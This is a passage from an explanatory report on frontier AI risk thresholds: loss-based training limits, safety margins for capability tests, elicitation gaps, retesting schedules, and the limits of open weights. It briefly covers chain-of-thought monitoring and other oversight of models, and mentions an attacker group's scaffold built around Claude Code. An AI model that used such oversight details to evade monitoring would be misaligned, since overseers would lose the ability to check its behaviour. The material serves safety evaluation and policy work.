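Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, claiming that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where. Pachocki predicts that something important will appear at the next level, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it yet. His forecast would be hard to prove wrong, but it is still a reason to prepare.

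He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on the concrete advance in understanding and monitoring models that they must make before going past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants companies to agree, by the time they first use such models, on how to test them and how to look for flaws in their safety cases. PYMNTS reported that he did not suggest a value for the first limit or a date.

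The main attraction of a limit on loss is that developers can forecast loss much better than abilities. A company could therefore know before a large run that the model was likely to cross the limit, and start work on safeguards months before there was a model to test. Unlike a limit on raw compute, a limit on loss also accounts for better pretraining algorithms.

Pachocki listed four weaknesses:

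- Companies use different training data and different test texts, which makes their figures hard to compare.
- Loss does not directly measure any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining. Reasoning at length greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. As models approach it, the figure will fall more slowly, while each small reduction may bring a larger gain in ability.

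The limit is difficult to choose when the lowest possible loss is unknown. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. If the lowest possible loss is 0.30, that is 13% of the possible reduction. If it is 0.60, that is 38%, which could be a much bigger step in capability even though the published figures would be the same.

Microsoft has shown that comparisons between companies are possible in at least one case. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, reported that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the set, and its model splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI's does. Suleyman acknowledged that this was a special case and suggested that companies might need to report loss per byte of text instead.

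Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a model splits text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 225, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Their loss per byte is the same.

Mowshowitz pointed out a more serious problem. In OpenAI's own figures, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the company's models improved enormously over those almost three years. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit on loss set somewhat below GPT-4's level would probably not have applied to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in that period and rated High for biological and chemical risk.

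The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. If the new method produces fewer tokens, later models would look worse than they were, hiding some real progress in pretraining. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text. Even so, a correction would have to be large to account for most of the improvement, because reasoning models clearly gained a lot from training that loss does not capture.

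From GPT-5.3 onwards, loss began to fall quickly again. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI. But he thinks AI could produce many pretraining improvements in quick succession as early as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics. If that happened, models could reach several new levels of loss before developers had learned what capabilities came with the first.

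Loss therefore works better as one trigger among several than as the only one. Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements but did not say which. The choice matters because a company that had reached the agreed loss limit could move its spending to reinforcement learning, scaffolds and run-time compute, and its models would keep improving with no change in loss.

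## How large a safety margin should be and when to test again

The EU Code of Practice tells developers to keep a safety margin but not how large to make it. One way to set its size is to require stronger safeguards as soon as

measured ability + expected growth + likely elicitation gap + allowance for error ≥ capability threshold

Expected growth is how much more capable the developer's models will probably become before the next test. The likely elicitation gap is how much more capability other people will probably get from the same model than the testers did. The allowance for error covers mistakes in the other estimates.

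METR (2024) proposed a similar procedure in an example protocol for testing whether AI agents could cause serious harm on their own. Testers turn a model's results into a time horizon, raise it to allow for further training and better elicitation, and compare the adjusted figure with the threshold. METR did not recommend a size for these adjustments. It gave only a bound that it called very conservative: a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

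A safety margin needs to be measured on an evenly spaced scale, which is partly why METR used time horizons. On a test with 100 tasks, going from 88 to 98 may take far more progress than going from 32 to 42, so a margin of ten tasks can represent different amounts of progress at different scores. Horizons have tended to double at a fairly regular pace, so a margin of one doubling represents roughly the same amount of progress whether the horizon is two hours or twenty. METR had not confirmed by experiment that its scale was even.

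### Where the numbers would come from

Past trends give a first estimate of growth. A developer can improve on that estimate because it knows how much compute its next training run will use and can forecast from small models. The growth term matters when the developer will keep training and using newer models between tests. If a released model's weights will not change, growth is zero, and the margin has to cover only the elicitation gap and errors.

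A developer can estimate the elicitation gap by retesting its old models with new scaffolds. If a model that scored 8 hours a year ago now reaches 12, the gap after one year is log₂(12/8), or about 0.6 of a doubling. This requires no new training run, but it may underestimate the gap for the next model, because newer models have gained more from extra run-time compute than older ones did.

A new model's failures can also help set the margin. In guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) suggested that testers fix failures that have an easy, general remedy, such as refusals or prompts cut short by a bug, or count those runs as successes. Testers would leave as failures those with no obvious remedy, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. If 10 of Heron's 68 failures were refusals, counting them as successes would raise its score from 32 to 42. METR called its recommendations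 informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

The developer should base its allowance for error on its own record of forecasts. Before each training run, it would write down the time horizon it expects, a range around it, and the scaffold, token budget and scoring rule it will use. Suppose the results of five such forecasts differ from the predictions by +0.2, +0.9, −0.1, +0.6 and +0.4 of a doubling. The average is +0.4, so the developer should raise its next forecast by that much. After this correction, the largest remaining miss is half a doubling, which is a starting point for the allowance, although five forecasts are too few to rely on.

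METR's guidelines include a similar check, in which testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe the margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score, and someone later compares the projected ability with what the model achieved.

A developer that keeps its forecasts private could discard the inaccurate ones without anyone outside knowing. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that national AI institutes hold confidential research plans, which independent experts would review before the researchers collect any data. Their proposal is meant for experiments with human participants, but the same arrangement would suit forecasts for a secret training run.

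The size of the allowance should depend on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, then under the formula given at the start, a developer should act when the probability of danger is above 5%. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 of a doubling. An allowance of one doubling then leaves about a 5% chance that the true figure is higher still. If a missed danger is only three times as bad, the cut-off is 25%, and an allowance of 0.4 of a doubling is enough. Vaccaro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to experiments. They want each study to be large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

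The allowance covers the combined error in measurement, growth and elicitation. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.35 of a doubling and the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 0.35 × √3, or about 0.6 of a doubling. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 1.05. A new training method could both speed up growth and make models better at using scaffolds, so the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A developer that added a separate worst-case allowance for each error would usually get a larger margin than it intended.

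### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, and the next test is in six months. Suppose also that better scaffolds will add half a doubling by then, and that the developer allows one doubling for error. These figures are assumptions to illustrate the rule. Half a doubling is moderate, because METR found no clear gain from commercial coding products and doubted that a specially trained model would more than double its horizon when run in one. One doubling matches the factor of two that METR has given as its usual margin of error.

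If d is the doubling time in months, expected growth over six months is 6/d doublings. The developer needs safeguards once the measured horizon reaches

40 hours ÷ 2^(6/d + 0.5 + 1)

The three doubling times below are ones that forecasters have used for recent or longer-term progress.

| Assumed doubling time | Growth in six months (doublings) | Total margin (doublings) | Safeguards required at |
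|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.86 | 2.36 | 7.8 hours |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 3 | 5 hours |
| 89 days | 2.05 | 3.55 | 3.4 hours |

With a four-month doubling time, growth makes up half of the margin. The next table keeps that doubling time and changes one other assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Safeguards required at |
|---|---|
| Next test in 3 months | 8.4 hours |
| Next test in 12 months | 1.8 hours |
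| No gain from better elicitation | 7.1 hours |
| Sevenfold gain from better elicitation | 1 hour |
| No allowance for error | 10 hours |
| Two doublings for error | 2.5 hours |

The sevenfold gain is AISI's estimate of how much a larger token budget helps on hacking tasks. It equals 2.8 doublings, almost as much as the whole margin in the original example. So if the testers used a small budget, the assumption about elicitation matters most. Moving from the slowest to the fastest growth rate changes the answer by a factor of only 2.3.

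A developer can do more about elicitation than about growth. If it tests with a large token budget, the measurement will include most of the sevenfold gain, and the developer won't have to guess it. The threshold must also use the same success rate as the measurement, because horizons at 80% success are much shorter than horizons at 50%.

### Choosing the date of the next test

The same formula can show how long a developer can wait before testing again. If a model's horizon is 10 hours and the threshold is 40, the model is two doublings below the threshold. Subtracting 1.5 doublings for elicitation and error leaves half a doubling for growth. That lasts two months if horizons double every four months, and about six weeks if they double every 89 days. A model with a horizon of 2.5 hours is four doublings below the threshold, which leaves 2.5 for growth, so the developer could wait ten months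 at the four-month rate. A fixed interval is therefore too long for models close to the threshold and needlessly short for weak ones.

Developers should test again sooner than planned after events such as a new scaffold doing much better on public tests, a large fall in the price of tokens, or a model exceeding its forecast by more than the allowance. Each of these means that a number used to set the margin is out of date.

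Developers also need time to build safeguards. Suppose safeguards take a year to build and horizons double every four months. To have them ready when a model reaches a 5-hour horizon, a developer has to start three doublings earlier, when its best model's horizon is about 38 minutes. A single margin therefore can't serve both purposes, and the developer needs an earlier warning level for starting work on safeguards.

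Some tests are too slow to repeat this often. Trials that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful can take months to plan, run and analyse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the result for a new model from its scores on cheaper benchmark tests. Researchers would run full trials with older models and calculate an uplift ratio for each, which is how well people do with the model divided by how well they do without it. They would then fit a formula to these results that predicts the ratio from a model's benchmark scores. A new trial would be necessary only as a spot check, or when the predicted ratio passed a level set in advance.

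This would save a lot of time, but the formula's accuracy would depend on the link between benchmark scores and practical help, which was weak in the laboratory trial with novices. A formula based on a few such trials could be badly wrong for a new kind of model.

### Enhancements that use up a test interval

An enhancement made without further training could have used up the fourfold test interval in Anthropic's first policy, and most of its sixfold margin. Suppose a model just passes its test, so that its effective compute is one sixth of the threshold. Someone then builds a scaffold that improves the model as much as five times the training compute would. The model's effective compute is now five sixths of the threshold, but the amount of training compute has not changed, so measuring it would not prompt the developer to test again.

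If the developer then trains a model with nearly four times the effective compute, and the scaffold works equally well with it, the combined factor is almost 20. The new model would be at more than three times the threshold before the next compute-based test, compared with two thirds of the threshold without the scaffold. Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth at least a factor of five on the test where they helped most.

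Anthropic's policy partly allowed for this by counting a model as having reached the threshold if enhancements costing less than 1% of the original training could get it there. But the rule covered only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. Anthropic could catch gains from later techniques only by testing again, which the policy required at least every three months.

A fair objection is that such gains are often narrow. Toolformer's tools, for instance, hardly helped with translation. If a fivefold gain on mathematics does not bring a model closer to helping with a biological weapon, lowering every threshold by a factor of five would restrict many harmless models.

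The best approach is to estimate the gap separately for each kind of dangerous task. A narrow gain does not matter if it only helps with harmless tasks, but an attacker will look for an enhancement that suits the attack rather than one that helps on average. Naptime, for example, was built specifically to find software flaws.

### An attempt to forecast enhancements

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how quickly enhancements add up. They wrote it for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of frontier models, because the danger from an openly released or stolen model depends on what people later build around it.

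They extended the list compiled by Davidson and colleagues and sorted the enhancements into five groups, such as tools, prompting and scaffolds. For each enhancement, they took the published gain and guessed how much smaller it would be on an average task. They then combined the groups, assuming that each additional group adds less. The largest gain counts in full, the next largest is raised to the power 0.6, the one after that to 0.6², and so on. Two groups with gains of 100 times and 10 times would together give a gain of 100 × 10^0.6, or about 400 times, instead of 1,000.

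On this basis, the total gain from enhancements had grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, enhancements alone would produce a fourfold gain, equal to Anthropic's old test interval, after about seven months, and a sixfold gain, equal to its whole margin, after about nine. The estimate depends heavily on how well enhancements combine. When Lifland and colleagues replaced 0.6 with values from 0.3 to 0.8, it ranged from fourfold to fortyfold a year.

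They asked readers not to take the figure too seriously. Many inputs were quick guesses, and an "average task" has no clear definition. The estimate also counts some gains that came from using more compute on each answer, but they had probably missed many enhancements. They expected these errors to roughly cancel out, but had no data to confirm this.

Their data end in 2023, before reasoning models, so the figure is a poor basis for a margin today. Their advice on how to get a better figure is more useful. They recommend keeping the model fixed, trying many combinations of enhancements, and measuring performance directly on tasks related to dangerous abilities. That would also avoid converting gains into training compute.

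### Objections to margins

False alarms waste compute on monitoring and lead to restrictions that take useful services away from people who would never misuse them. In the worked example with a four-month doubling time, requiring safeguards at 5 hours instead of 40 brings them forward by three doublings, or a year.

That year is a reasonable measure of the burden of a false alarm. If progress continues, the developer would soon have needed the safeguards anyway, so most false alarms only lead it to adopt them early. If progress stops, the developer can lower its growth estimate at the next test and relax the restrictions.

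METR suggested that a developer whose model crosses the warning threshold should often pause and build a better test before adopting expensive safeguards. METR recognized that a company under pressure could design the new test to produce the result it wants, and therefore called for independent experts to examine any replacement.

A safety margin is of little use on a saturated test, because the test can't show how far the model is from the threshold. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy has called for harder tests that resist saturation and can show that a serious risk exists as well as rule one out.

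A large margin helps with this problem up to a point, because it moves the decision from 40 hours, where METR has no tasks, to about 5 hours, where it has plenty. But once a model has passed 5 hours, the test gives little help in deciding whether the next level of safeguards is also necessary. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, METR's protocol sensibly defaults to treating the model as above it unless repeated testing brings the whole 95% confidence interval below the threshold. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview reached 55 hours, so the model would count as above 40 hours. More runs would not have narrowed that interval much, because METR had too few long tasks.

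The most serious difficulty is that with a large enough margin, every new frontier model counts as dangerous, so the rule doesn't help a developer choose between them. Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, was already above all three levels in the example.

A developer can shrink the margin by reducing its uncertainty. Suppose it tests every month, finds from its records that outside scaffolds add only a quarter of a doubling in that time, and cuts its forecast errors enough that half a doubling is a sufficient allowance for them. With horizons doubling every four months, the total margin falls from three doublings to one, and safeguards become necessary at 20 hours instead of 5, which gives companies a good reason to invest in testing. If every new model still falls within the margin after that work, the developer should say that it probably can't show any of them is safe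 without safeguards.

Several levels of safeguards would also help, with the cheapest starting first. A time horizon measured mostly on programming tasks is only a rough guide to danger, because a model can reach 12 hours on those tasks and still be far from a threshold in biology.

A company that keeps a safety margin may also fall behind rivals that don't. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for making its promises conditional, although it said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until governments set up such a system, auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work.

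Rivals' behaviour affects what a margin can achieve, but not how close a given model is to a threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that many companies compare new models with existing AI systems instead of with what people could do without AI. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, they can all pass, and the industry gradually accepts risks it would once have rejected. Anthropic's first policy ruled this out by excluding other companies' language models from its baseline.

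Many parts of the rule also take too little time or money to affect competition. For example, recording a forecast or running an old model in a new scaffold does not delay a release. Companies most need a common rule for delays and restrictions, because these do affect competition.

### When no margin is reliable

Sometimes a developer can't put a useful number on the elicitation gap. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for run-time compute, where gains follow fairly regular curves. Forecasting is harder for scaffolds, and harder still for restricted assets such as classified data, because outsiders can't measure their current effect. Goemans and colleagues also describe other measures that depend less on a single forecast.

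One approach is to define the test by what an actor with given resources could get from the model in a given time. A developer might specify a criminal group with two experienced hackers, $50,000 and six months, then give its testers similar resources. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* points out that company thresholds often fail to say whether they assume a novice or an expert, and that tests without expert users may underestimate the risk. Goemans and colleagues accept that even with a well-chosen actor, testers won't find everything that users eventually discover.

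Developers can also share elicitation methods with each other, independent testers and governments. A technique that one company finds may work on another company's model, and each would otherwise have to discover it separately. Security agencies could run tests with classified data that companies aren't allowed to see. But a good elicitation method can also help others draw more capability from a model, so those involved would have to keep some of what they share secret.

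After release, a developer can watch for improvements that its testers missed. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards for agents, code-sharing sites, research papers and social media, and retesting released models when a promising technique appears. Companies could also exchange information about how attackers use their models. Public leaderboards would not have revealed, for example, the complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in autumn 2025.

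Staged access gives this monitoring time to work. Anthropic's first policy allowed a small group of vetted users with a legitimate need to use a model with dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer releases a model to 50 security companies for three months before selling it more widely. If one of them doubles the model's score with a new scaffold, the developer learns about the gap while it can still tighten safeguards or withdraw access. The trial won't show what thousands of other users might find, but it lets the developer observe some of what it would otherwise have to estimate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* applies a similar idea inside the company, with separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

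Rules can also apply to the systems people build on top of models. Most of these, such as language tutors and customer-service agents, do not extend what a model can do in any dangerous way, and Goemans and colleagues see little point in making their builders run safety tests. But a company whose coding agent is far more capable than the underlying model is well placed to test the two together, because it knows the scaffold better than the model's developer does. Regulators would have to find the few such companies among a very large number, which would be hard.

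Groups of agents need their own tests, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing agents together, limiting what they can access, and giving each agent a unique identifier so that investigators can trace its actions.

Cloud providers could help detect attackers who rely on heavy run-time compute. They could check customers' identities, scan a limited share of activity for signs of misuse, and look for unusual patterns of computing. Goemans and colleagues think these methods would work best together. A sudden rise in compute is weak evidence of misuse on its own, but together with a warning from a content filter it might justify a closer look at one account. Privacy law, customers' trade secrets and the cost of scanning could all prevent such monitoring. It is also unclear whether an attacker's use of compute would stand out from that of ordinary customers.

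Public resilience means making harmful acts harder to complete and easier to recover from, whatever tools people use, so it does not depend on controlling the model. For instance, the United States' AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Someone who gets a dangerous design from an AI model still has to obtain the material, and screening can make that harder.

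Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that it is too early for many of these measures and that trying all of them would spread resources thinly. They reply that preparation should begin before the present approach has clearly failed. Their reply is persuasive for steps that need few resources, such as watching for new scaffolds and retesting old models. The case for large-scale monitoring of cloud customers is much weaker until someone shows that it can work without serious harm to privacy.

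### Why open weights leave fewer options

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't add safeguards later, so its estimate of the elicitation gap has to cover improvements for as long as people keep using the model. In the example, the threshold is 40 hours, with one doubling allowed for error. If the developer hosts the model and will test it again in six months, growth is zero and the elicitation gap is half a doubling, so the model needs safeguards once its horizon reaches about 14 hours. If the developer is instead considering publishing the weights, and better scaffolds would add half a doubling every six months for three years, the gap is three doublings, and the developer shouldn't publish them if the model's horizon is above 2.5 hours.

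Gains on one model probably won't continue at a steady rate for that long. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. But users of open weights can also fine-tune the model however they like and remove its refusals. Anthropic's first policy acknowledged that a model with dangerous abilities might be unable to pass its safety tests if the company released the weights.

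Several of the other measures also stop working. The developer can still watch for new scaffolds, but it can only warn people about what it finds. Staged access ends on the day of publication, although a developer can first offer the model through its own servers for several months and publish the weights only if nobody finds a large improvement. Cloud providers can monitor people who rent computers from them, but not those who run the model on their own machines. Safety therefore depends mostly on careful testing before publication and public resilience afterwards.
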